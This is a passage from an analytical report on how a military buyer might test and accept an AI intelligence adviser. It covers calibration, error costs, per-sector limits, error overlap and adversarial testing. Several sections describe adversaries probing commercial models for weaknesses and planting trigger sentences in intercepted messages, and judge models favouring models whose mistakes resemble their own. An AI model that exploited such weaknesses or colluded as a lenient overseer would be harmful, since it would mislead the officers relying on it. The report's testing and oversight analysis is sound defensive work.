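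Asking analysts and the adviser for probabilities removes part of the problem, because each officer can then decide what probability is high enough to act on. But the buyer still has to choose how to score those probabilities, and every scoring method gives some errors more weight than others.

### Value choices in an accuracy requirement

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act, which demands an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but does not define it. The act exempts military systems, but a defence buyer must also select the metrics, decide how to balance them, choose the test data and set the acceptable level of accuracy. Each choice affects who bears the errors, even if the people making it regard it as purely technical.

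Their main example is an app for detecting the skin cancer melanoma. Its makers claimed it was 99.8 per cent accurate. Like the system that never warns, an app that never detected melanoma could score about as well in the general population, because the cancer is rare.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that any multiplier for misses, such as the 20 in the example above, assumes that people can weigh a death against, say, a health system's efficiency, which some philosophers reject. A commander might similarly refuse to measure soldiers' lives against cancelled leave, but still has to decide when to move units. Any rule for that decision implies a ratio between lives and leave, and writing the ratio down at least lets others object to it.

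Asking several people for the number means choosing whom to ask. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026), which derives error costs from disagreement among human annotators, warns that these costs can reproduce the annotators' biases and recommends reporting who was in the group. Air force planners, for example, might well consider a missed ground attack less serious than the infantry would.

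### Too sure or too alarmed

Because the miscalibration term is squared, it shows the size of an adviser's error but not its direction. The four advisers below each give a high probability to half the questions and a low probability to the rest. All four have a miscalibration of 0.04.

| Adviser | High forecasts | Low forecasts | Confidence index | Average forecast minus attack rate | Avoidable loss per decision |
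|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 80% stated, 60% happened | 20% stated, 40% happened | +0.20 | 0 | 750,000 |
| Underconfident | 60% stated, 80% happened | 40% stated, 20% happened | −0.20 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Overpredicting | 80% stated, 60% happened | 40% stated, 20% happened | 0 | +0.20 | 250,000 |
| Underpredicting | 60% stated, 80% happened | 20% stated, 40% happened | 0 | −0.20 | 750,000 |

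The confidence index is Mandel and Barnes's signed measure, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. As with the alarmist adviser, it does not reveal errors that all lean towards alarm or all lean away from it. The average forecast reveals those errors but not overconfidence or underconfidence, so a buyer needs both figures.

Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, make the same distinction, between over- or under-extremity and over- or under-prediction. Their model uses log odds. In a simple version, with *f* for the stated probability and *q* for the true frequency,

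log(f/(1 − f)) = β + α log(q/(1 − q))

A perfectly calibrated adviser has α = 1 and β = 0. The overconfident adviser in the table has an α of about 3.4 and a β of 0, and the overpredicting one has an α of 1 and a β of about 0.98.

The last column of the table assumes that moving a unit costs 2.5 million and that an unprepared unit loses 10 million, so officers move when the risk exceeds 25 per cent. The overconfident adviser estimates the risk at 20 per cent when it is 40, and the officer wrongly stays. The underconfident adviser estimates it at 40 per cent when it is 20, and the officer moves unnecessarily, which is the less expensive mistake. If moving cost 3.5 million, the sizes of the two expected losses would swap.

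Mandel and Barnes argue that overconfidence in intelligence is usually more harmful than underconfidence, because an underconfident analyst has good judgement that later correction can bring out. This is a sensible default, but the swap shows that it does not hold for every decision.

In the Canadian unit, the average forecast was within about 0.6 percentage points of the share of events that happened. This doesn't rule out general alarmism, because the unit worded some statements to say that an event would happen and others to say that it would not. An alarmed analyst would overrate statements that an attack would come and underrate statements that it would not, and the two errors could cancel in the average.

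Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88 per cent confidence on average but were right 79 per cent of the time. Their overconfidence grew as questions got harder, whereas the Canadian analysts became more underconfident. The tasks were very different, but a squared measure would hide even this clear a difference, because squaring removes the direction of the error.

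Models may also favour their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared how confident models were in an answer when it came from them and when it came from the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had proposed them but as high as 60 per cent when the model had. A tester could check for this by presenting the adviser's assessment as an officer's draft and asking for the probability again.

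### Separate limits for each error

The simplest fix is to limit misses and false alarms separately. A contract might allow the adviser to miss up to 20 per cent of attacks and raise false alarms in up to 5 per cent of quiet weeks. Adviser A would just pass, with rates of 20 and 4.2 per cent, and adviser B would fail because it misses 60 per cent of attacks.

An acceptance standard must limit both false alarms and missed warnings, because a system that always warns never misses an attack. For screening tasks where misses are serious, *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends reporting the share of real cases detected at a cut-off chosen beforehand. It also recommends reporting the share of negative cases correctly cleared, the precision at the event's real-world rate, and the cost at that cut-off.

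Only the 50 attacks among the 1,000 questions count towards the limit on misses, so checking that limit reliably would take more data. A's 10 misses are compatible with a true miss rate of about 11 to 33 per cent. The buyer could be 95 per cent confident that an adviser's true miss rate is below 20 per cent only if it missed no more than five of the 50.

Separate limits can also exclude the system that does the least harm overall. D fails the false-alarm limit even when a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, although D would then cause 300 units of harm and A 540. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that keeping metrics separate makes the priorities more visible but does not avoid choosing them, because whoever sets the limits must still make that choice.

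### Scores weighted towards the decision

A buyer who wants a single score can restrict it to the probabilities that matter. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions about costs behind common metrics. The Brier score weights all values of C/L equally, while log loss, another proper score, puts very heavy weight on the extremes. The usual calibration error does not correspond to any set of costs for yes-or-no decisions, so a better calibration figure does not guarantee better decisions on average.

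Flores and colleagues derive a Brier score for officers whose C/L lies between two values, *a* and *b*:

S = [mean (o − f′)² − mean (o − o′)²] / (b − a)

Here f′ is the forecast with any figure below *a* raised to *a* and any figure above *b* lowered to *b*, and o′ is the outcome adjusted in the same way. When *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, S is the ordinary Brier score. As before, half of S is the average avoidable loss as a share of L.

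Suppose C/L lies between 4 and 10 per cent, and the three advisers attach calibrated probabilities to their answers. When they warn, A and B give a probability of 50 per cent and D gives 19 per cent. When they do not warn, A gives about 1 per cent, B about 3 per cent and D about 0.3 per cent.

| Adviser | Misses | False alarms | Brier score | Score for C/L of 4–10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
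| B | 30 | 20 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| D | 2 | 200 | 0.041 | 0.032 |

B narrowly beats D on the ordinary score but does much worse on the restricted one. B gains on the ordinary score by giving 50 per cent where D gives 19, but every officer in this range would move at either figure.

Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer. Doctors disagree about whether a patient's risk should exceed 1.66, 2 or 3 per cent before they offer a preventive drug. A model tuned to a 2 per cent cut-off had the worst overall Brier score of the four models, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. But when the scoring covered only cut-offs between 1.66 and 3 per cent, it had the best score by about 18 per cent. Commanders who cannot agree on an exact value for a missed attack may still be able to agree on a range.

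Under the restricted score, an adviser gains nothing by misreporting its estimate, but it can report 50 per cent when its estimate is 90 without penalty, because the score treats both as 10. A buyer who cares about figures outside the range should report the ordinary score too.

Evidence that weighted scores predict real value is encouraging but thin. In benchmark tests by Schneider and colleagues, these scores came closest to ranking models by how well they served the decisions the scores were designed for. In a case study of a wind farm selling electricity, they compared each metric's ranking of models with the ranking by payoff. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the weighted scores reached 0.16 and calibration error −0.24. The 0.16 was the best result, but it is a weak relationship and sometimes fell below zero in repeated tests.

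Meteorologists already use weighted scores for comparisons much like testing a new system against an incumbent. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) compares an AI weather model with a conventional one using a score that counts only rainfall thresholds above a chosen level.

Scoring only the weeks when an attack came, as inquiries into intelligence failures tend to do, can favour forecasters who exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The weights used in scoring should therefore depend on the decisions at stake and never on what happened afterwards.

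### Results by theatre

Average scores can also hide where the errors fall. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked models to classify 1,000 violent or political events from each of two countries, Nigeria and Cameroon. Llama 3.2 3B correctly classified 78.5 per cent of the Nigerian events and 68.8 per cent of the Cameroonian ones. Gemma 3 4B labelled 18.3 per cent of battles as violence against civilians but never labelled violence against civilians as a battle. These models are small and far weaker than the best of 2026, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the rates.

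Two models that Muki and Owolabi trained on African conflict data exceeded 94 per cent accuracy in both countries studied. In Nigeria, however, they treated violence by state forces as legitimate 36.5 per cent more often than violence by other groups in the same tactical circumstances. A buyer who checked only accuracy by country would have missed this, so reports should also break results down by actor.

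Forecasting errors can cluster too. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) mapped the errors of a model that predicts where conflict will occur. Misses increased where fighting spread, in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan, and false alarms increased where it declined, in north-eastern Nigeria. Some false alarms there may have been reasonable, because the long-term risk remained after Boko Haram retreated in 2015. The study set its cut-off so that the model would predict about as many conflicts as had occurred in the last month of training data. This method is convenient for drawing a map, but it sets the balance between misses and false alarms without taking account of the consequences of either.

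### Net gains that move the harm

Suppose the 50 attacks in the earlier example fell in two sectors.

| | Missed in the north (40 attacks) | Missed in the south (10 attacks) | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Adviser A | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Replacing the analysts with A would mean 15 fewer surprise attacks overall but three more in the south.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a lower death toll does not justify shifting harm from one group to another. They imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They also quote another researcher's example, in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They hold that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as human drivers overall and should also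 avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups.

Designers can shift risk deliberately. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a patent for a vehicle that moves within its lane, away from a large truck and towards a small car, because a crash with the car would be less severe. The total risk falls, but the people in the small car bear more of it and may gain nothing.

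Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which one improvement hides the harm done by another change. In their example, cars with a computer driver have 10 per cent fewer deaths, but the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, and the computer driver itself makes the cars less safe. The same could happen if a vendor supplied an adviser together with a new sensor feed. The buyer should give the comparison analysts the same feed before crediting the adviser with the improvement.

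The main objection to limits for each group is that they can prevent a change that saves lives overall. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding risk transfer may reduce the total benefit, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that some constraints might reduce net safety. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) considers a related objection, that slowing automation harms the people who die in the meantime, and calls it perhaps the strongest argument against research on vehicle ethics. In the example, a rule that no sector may do worse would keep the analysts in place, and 15 more attacks would come without warning.

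A military buyer has a reason for such limits that a road regulator lacks, because an enemy can learn where the warnings fail and attack there. A misses 5 per cent of attacks in the north and 80 per cent in the south, while the analysts miss half in both. If more than 60 per cent of attacks came in the south, A would miss more than the analysts overall. So a net gain measured on last year's attacks could disappear if the enemy moved more of its attacks south.

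Limits for each sector are also hard to test. With only ten attacks in the south, chance could easily explain the difference between five misses and eight. If an adviser that is truly as good as the analysts has an 80 per cent chance of passing in each of ten sectors, it has only an 11 per cent chance of passing in all ten, assuming the results are independent.

The buyer can sometimes avoid the dilemma by dividing the work. If A covers the north and the analysts keep the south, they miss seven attacks in total, fewer than either would miss alone, and neither sector is worse off than before.

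## Models that match people on average but fail differently

A buyer can check an adviser's misses and false alarms in every sector and still accept one whose errors surprise everyone who works with it. Suppose the analysts are wrong on 10 per cent of questions and the adviser on 5 per cent, with fewer errors of each kind in every sector. The adviser easily beats the human baseline, but it may still make some errors that no analyst would, such as miscounting the tanks in a photograph after correctly summarising a 40-page report.

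### The Reuters rule

Many companies accept AI tools because they beat people on average. In *Companies want AI to be better than the average human*, Kahn (2025) cites Simon Robinson, the executive editor of Reuters, who explained that Reuters will not use an AI tool to produce news unless its average error rate is lower than that of people doing the same task. Reuters began translating stories automatically because the software now makes fewer errors on average than human translators.

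The oil company BP gave a language model the exam that its safety engineers must pass. The model scored 92 per cent, above both the pass mark and the average human grade. Utham Ali, who is in charge of BP's responsible AI policy, said that the other 8 per cent worried the team. They wanted to know how often people would have missed those questions and why the model had. Because BP's experts could not explain the errors, they were not confident enough to use the model.

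A buyer with a human baseline already has the data to answer the first of BP's questions. For each question the adviser got wrong, the tester looks up the share of staff who got it right. If most of the staff also got it wrong, the error is familiar and the headquarters probably already has checks for it. If nearly all of them got it right, the existing checks may not cover it.

The Reuters rule suits translation better than safety engineering, because an editor can correct a mistranslated sentence within the hour. Kahn objects that in riskier work the average matters less than performance on the most consequential cases. A system that reads medical scans could find more anomalies than doctors do and still miss more of the most aggressive cancers. A buyer who knows which cases are the worst can address this by setting separate limits for them. Such limits help less with unfamiliar errors,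 because the buyer does not know where to set them.

Kahn also suggests that some of the unease about strange errors comes from a wish for control. Self-driving cars might reduce deaths overall but still occasionally drive into the white side of a truck against a cloudy sky. People find such deaths harder to accept than those from ordinary crashes. In a military AI adviser, though, predictable errors are useful because officers have to decide which of its answers to check.

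### Easy questions that good models miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent. They reached 100 per cent when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably.

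An officer who relies on an adviser all day needs it to be consistent. If an adviser is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 54 per cent chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. That is a problem for anyone who wants an adviser to read maps or aerial photographs. But the exam exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrongly and the failure would look absurd. The exam is therefore better evidence of where strange errors occur than of how common they are.

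People can far outperform models on particular visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1 per cent, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 items. Claude Fable 5 solved three, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. A buyer who knew only those results would have been unlikely to predict such a low score.

Such gaps can also close quickly. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7 per cent from nine people without specialist knowledge. Its makers once stated on their website that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent, but have since struck the claim out. Models' errors may also become more like people's. *A Study of Commonsense Reasoning over Visual Object Properties* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 made fewer "unnatural" errors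 than other models, although it was still about 20 per cent below people at counting. In one case, a person and a model overlooked the same turtle in the water. The list of an adviser's odd failures therefore needs updating with every new version, and so do any officers' habits that the new version disrupts.

### Human patterns with other mistakes

Testers can take little reassurance from finding that a model struggles with the same things as people do, as Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *CogBattery*. They gave 54 models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the answers with published human results.

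One test presents a series of letters, and the participant says whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance. People and models both responded "match" to lures more often than to other non-matching letters. But the models also responded "match" to those other letters far more often than people did. A tester who checked only the effect of the lures would have concluded that the models made the same kinds of mistakes as people.

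| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating nine digits in order | 32.7% correct | 75.0% correct |
| Repeating three digits backwards | 96.1% correct | 61.1% correct |
| Naming a colour label beside a conflicting word | 92.5% correct | 55.5% correct |
| False alarms on ordinary letters | 7.1% | 32.8% |

The models average 68 per cent across the two tasks with digits, and the people average 64. A buyer who saw only those averages would judge the models slightly better and would not know that they fail nearly four times in ten when reversing three digits. The models still had the digits in their input when they answered, which explains their success with long lists and makes their failures with short ones more surprising.

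These rates do not apply to the best advisers now on sale. Hou and colleagues tested 54 models, all with downloadable weights, and the largest has 141 billion parameters. No people took the text versions of the tasks, so some of the differences may come from the adaptation. Among the nine larger models that answered directly, the gap on the colour task had mostly disappeared, but they still gave more false alarms than people on ordinary letters. Larger models were not consistently closer to people, so a buyer cannot assume that a more capable adviser will make errors more like a person's.

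### Crisis decisions

Wargames allow a comparison closer to an adviser's work. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models, instructed to simulate teams of people, played the same game separately. The two sets of decisions overlapped considerably when all actions counted equally, but agreement on individual actions was less consistent. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and the more capable GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the difference was not statistically significant, so these counts may overstate the agreement.

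Some of the differences would be hard for a reviewer to anticipate. The briefing normally listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Including that list made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Describing all the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' decisions. These models are now old. The game also has no best action, so the study shows that the models behaved differently from the experts but not who was wrong.

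*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, but compared them with students on American MBA programmes. Both groups chose actions in four simulations, including a dispute over Greenland. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have agreed with the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. The study does not report how often two groups of students would agree with each other, so readers cannot tell how unusual the models' choices were.

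An adviser can also look cautious on average but occasionally recommend something extreme. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, without a human comparison group. In the crisis scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of its answers. It also recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent. At that rate, a staff that saw 20 independent answers would have a 68 per cent chance of seeing no recommendation to use nuclear weapons.

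### Errors that reviewers miss

Most headquarters would have somebody review an adviser's output, and reviewers look for the kinds of mistakes they know. Suppose human analysts make errors in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors, which leaves a final error rate of 2 per cent. An AI adviser with an error rate of only 5 per cent would leave a higher final rate, 3.5 per cent, if reviewers caught only 30 per cent of its errors. They would have to catch 60 per cent to keep the final rate at 2 per cent.

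People are at first poor at predicting where a model will fail. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), participants predicted whether a model would answer a question about an image correctly. They scored 54 per cent, where always predicting success would score 50. They often expected the model to get counting questions right, although models at the time were bad at counting. Models are still bad at it, and answered only 4.6 to 27.5 per cent of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026) correctly.

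The participants in the 2017 study were new to the model, and people can learn a system's faults if they get quick feedback. A buyer can speed this up by giving reviewers a list of known failures and telling them to recount every vehicle in a photograph, however fluent the text is. The buyer can also measure the catch rate by having testers put real errors made by analysts and by the adviser into draft reports, without saying which is which, and count how many of each kind the reviewers find.

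### Weak points an enemy can search for

In 2023 an amateur won 14 of 15 games against a Go program stronger than any human champion. Researchers later tried three ways of defending such programs, but new attacks got past all of them.

Small changes to a prompt can mislead a language model. Kahn describes research in which adding an irrelevant sentence about how much cats sleep to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance that a reasoning model would get it wrong. An enemy who knows of such a weakness could plant a sentence that triggers it in radio traffic that the other side is sure to intercept.

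An enemy who can rent the same commercial model can search it for weaknesses in private. If one input in 10,000 triggers a serious error, 100,000 trial questions should reveal about ten such errors. Armies have always tried to deceive opposing staffs, often successfully, but they cannot test a deception thousands of times on the actual analysts. A buyer can make the search harder by using a private version of the model, but this protects the adviser only if the public version does not share its weaknesses.

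### Twenty desks and one model

Suppose 20 desks assess the same warning, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least half of the desks are wrong about 7 times in a million. If all 20 instead repeat the answer of one model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, they are all wrong whenever it is. At least half of the desks are then wrong about 7,000 times as often, even though the average number of wrong desks has fallen from two to one.

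Whether this is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of wrong desks. If each wrong desk adds the same harm, the model halves the total. But units that were warned can often help those that were not, and when every desk is wrong, no unit has been warned. If harm grows with the square of the number of wrong desks, the single model causes about 3.4 times as much harm on average as the 20 independent desks.

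Real analysts are not independent either, because they read the same reports, attend the same courses and hear the same rumours. In 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly and wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

Even occasional shared errors change the comparison greatly. Suppose an enemy deception succeeds in 5 per cent of cases, and each analyst then has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong. In all other cases each analyst is wrong 7.4 per cent of the time, which keeps the overall error rate at 10 per cent. At least half of the 20 desks are then wrong together about 4.4 times in 100, nearly as often as with the single model. A buyer who assumes that analysts err independently will therefore overestimate what the headquarters loses by moving to one model. The buyer can use the analysts' past assessments of the same events to measure how often they were wrong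 together.

Copies of a model do not always give the same answer. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Taking the most common of several answers removes some random errors, but not errors that the model makes most of the time.

The officers at the desks can also keep an error shared by all copies of the model from becoming an error at every desk. If each officer has a 60 per cent chance of rejecting the model's wrong answer, independently of the others, at least half the desks are wrong together about 1.2 times in 100 instead of 5. Officers are less likely to reject an unfamiliar error, and a convincing explanation from the model could mislead them all at once.

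### Measuring error overlap

The Pentagon could give different desks different models, since it has agreements with eight companies, but this would help only if the models failed on different questions.

Counting how often two models agree does not settle this, because good models agree mostly by being right. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, they are both right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent. They therefore agree on 82 per cent by chance. Error overlap is the agreement beyond that level. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an established measure of it, error consistency:

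k = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here *c* is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance, *e*, depends only on their accuracies, a₁ and a₂:

e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

A *k* of 0 means the models' answers overlap no more than those of independent models would, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. If the two models with 90 per cent accuracy agree on 94 per cent of questions, *k* is (0.94 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.67. They are then both wrong on 7 per cent of questions, seven times the rate expected by chance.

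Goel and colleagues point out that this measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how sure each model is. With a cut-off at 50 per cent, forecasts of 49 and 51 per cent count as opposites, while 51 and 99 count as the same. Their own measure, CAPA, takes the probability that each model gives to every possible answer and calculates how often the two would agree if each picked answers at random with those probabilities. It then subtracts chance agreement in the same way.

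A study using CAPA found that the mistakes of popular models became more similar as the models became more capable. In the same study, nine models judged other models' answers, and each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of such questions, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51 per cent to 41. A headquarters that wants a second model to check the first should therefore measure beforehand how similar their mistakes are.

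Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer tests of vision also suggest that models' errors overlap. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. On each task that five or more models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. That much agreement is striking when there are 11 possible causes, though people would show the same pattern on a puzzle with one obvious trap.

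Raw counts of shared failures are harder to interpret. In *HumanSightBench*, all the models failed the same 61.8 per cent of the counting items, but they were so bad at counting that many shared failures would have happened by chance. If each model is right 15 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, three models would all fail the same item 61 per cent of the time, and ten would do so only 20 per cent of the time. The active-vision exam is evidence against a shared pattern of failure, because the few items one model solved were often not the ones another solved.

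Staying with one vendor may preserve a weakness from one model generation to the next. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulated nuclear crises, found "striking parallels" with the behaviour of earlier models in a different strategy game. In that game, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, and OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this was disastrous for them. These differences are in strategic style, so they are only indirect evidence about factual errors.

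### When different errors help

An adviser whose errors differ from the analysts' is harder to review but may work better alongside them. The next table assumes that the adviser and an analyst are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions. When they disagree, an officer has to pick one of the two answers.

| Error overlap (*k*) | Both wrong | They disagree | Final errors if the officer picks correctly half the time | 70% of the time | Always |
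|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 10% | 6.4% | 1% |
| 0.33 | 4% | 12% | 10% | 7.6% | 4% |
| 0.67 | 7% | 6% | 10% | 8.8% | 7% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Low overlap between the officer's errors and the model's leaves room for improvement, but only if the officer has some ability to tell which answer is right. Stated confidence may not help much. In *CogBattery*'s question-answering test, people gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. On the same measure, the models' stated confidence scored 57 per cent, while the probabilities they computed internally for the two options scored 76 per cent in the 41 models with enough data. A buyer could ask the vendor to supply those probabilities along with the text.

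Evidence on how people and AI perform together is mixed. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should test human–AI teams rather than focus on whether AI can beat people. In one study they cite, people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89 to 96 per cent accuracy, better than either alone. In a study of creative work, non-experts who asked a language model for feedback came closer to expert quality. But experts did worse when the model did the main writing, because its draft anchored their thinking. Other research they cite found that adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust.

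Kulveit and colleagues are arguing for team testing, so their examples don't show how often teams succeed, and none is military. The examples do show that whether an adviser helps can depend on how people use it. The finding on anchoring suggests having analysts record their own estimates before they see the adviser's, which also keeps their errors separate from the adviser's.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that testing people and models together is slow and expensive. They propose testing a model alone for basic screening, then using simulated people to develop ways of working together, and finally testing systems close to deployment with real participants. Simulated people would be a poor substitute in that final stage because they probably show less fatigue and bias than real users. In the Taiwan wargame, even a team of simulated sociopaths played much like any other.

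### Testing the average and the worst case

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing calls for separate tests of average and worst-case performance. The guidebook does not yet cover generative AI, but a buyer could require the same tests in a contract for an adviser built on a language model.

Testers measure average performance with questions drawn at random from the work the adviser will do, but to measure worst-case performance they search for conditions that make the adviser fail.

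A random sample is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose an adviser is certain and wrong whenever a report contains a particular kind of irrelevant sentence, and one question in 1,000 has such a sentence. A test of 1,390 questions, the number needed for the earlier margin of 0.01, has a 25 per cent chance of including none. If it includes one, that failure adds only about 0.0007 to the Brier score. An enemy who learns of the weakness can put such a sentence into every message, and the adviser's score on those questions will be close to 1.

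Testers can search for such weaknesses by taking questions the adviser answers correctly and changing details that should not affect the answer. They can reorder the reports, add an irrelevant sentence or rotate a photograph. They can also repeat the question unchanged. They record the share of questions on which the adviser fails at least one version. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeated runs and random answer orders for a similar reason, and they also vary the country that the model advises. Changing the country needs more care in an acceptance test, because France and North Korea may need different advice.

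The result depends on how thoroughly the testers search for failures. If each version of a question has an independent 3 per cent chance of producing a failure, 26 per cent of questions will show at least one failure when testers try ten versions, and 95 per cent will when they try 100. A contract that limits worst-case failures therefore has to specify the number of versions, along with the time and access the testers get. To compare the adviser with people, testers should give different versions to different analysts, because an analyst who sees the same question ten times will remember the first answer.

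Testers also have to decide how many of the failures to show the developer. The developer needs to see failures to fix them, but could then train the model on only those examples and leave similar failures in place. If testers share half of the failed examples and keep the rest for the retest, they can see whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or only the examples it was shown. The full list needs as much protection as any other military secret, because an enemy could use it to make the model fail.

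## Rules that combine the standards

When a contract tests both average and worst-case performance, an adviser can pass one test and fail the other. Regulators of railways, air traffic and self-driving cars also combine several standards, and each decides differently which standard prevails when they conflict.

### Railways: a method for each hazard

A company that makes a significant change to a European railway has to show that the risks are acceptable, and the European Union (2013) allows three methods. The company can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk and check it against a legal limit.

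The company lists the hazards and can use a different method for each. Every hazard that is not negligible needs an accepted method, but one is enough. Good results on one hazard therefore cannot offset bad results on another, as they can in an average score.

An older system can serve as the comparator only if it has proved acceptably safe in use and would still be approved today. It must also have similar functions and run under similar conditions. Surgical meshes were not subject to such a rule, and old ones served as comparators for new ones. A company that cannot show that its system is at least as safe as the comparator must add safety measures, using one of the other methods.

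Amendments by the European Commission (2015) set numerical legal limits for technical failures. A failure that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident may occur at most once in a billion operating hours. For a less severe "critical" accident, the limit is once in 10 million hours.

The amended European Union rules allow a country to demand a stricter limit than these if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. They also allow a company to use a looser limit for a particular hazard if it shows that the existing level will still be maintained. Maintaining the existing level of safety therefore takes priority over meeting the fixed limit when the two standards conflict.

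The company chooses the method, and the independent assessor may not impose one. A defence buyer should not copy this rule, because a vendor would choose whichever standard was easiest for its product to meet. Suppose an adviser falls short of all three standards, and each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. If the vendor can choose the standard after seeing the results, the chance of a wrong acceptance rises to about 14 per cent. The buyer should therefore choose the standard before testing starts.

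### Air traffic: a method for each degree of novelty

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. The *Separation Standards Working Group Final Report* (2006), written for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes two ways to show that a smaller distance is safe. Both come from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Planners can compare the new arrangement with one that regulators already consider safe, or calculate its risk and check it against a fixed "target level of safety".

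The working group considered comparison appropriate for incremental changes and thought that major ones might need the fixed target. Regulators used comparison to justify cutting the gap between aircraft on final approach from 3 to 2.5 nautical miles, because most of the hazards were no worse at the shorter distance. They used the fixed target for simultaneous landings on closely spaced parallel runways, which relied on a new monitoring system. The evidence included calculations, cockpit simulations and demonstration flights.

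Comparison with an incumbent system tends to be too cautious. One of ICAO's criteria for treating a new system as similar to the old one is that it keeps aircraft at least as far apart, which would rule out any reduction in separation. ICAO therefore lets planners offset a shorter distance with, for example, better navigation.

The fixed target needs data on rare events, and such data are often missing. The calculation for the parallel runways assumed that an aircraft might suddenly turn 30 degrees towards its neighbour and not respond to any instructions. Pilots had flown such approaches for more than 40 years, but the FAA had no official data on how often this happened.

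The target was derived from a comparison. In the late 1950s, British regulators considering automatic landing systems studied nearly 20 airline accidents and found a rate of about one per million landings. They required the new systems to fail no more than once in 10 million landings. Planners for the North Atlantic later also aimed to make flights ten times as safe as existing ones. A defence buyer whose analysts score 0.15 could similarly require a score 20 per cent lower and write 0.12 into the contract.

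### Britain: careful and competent drivers

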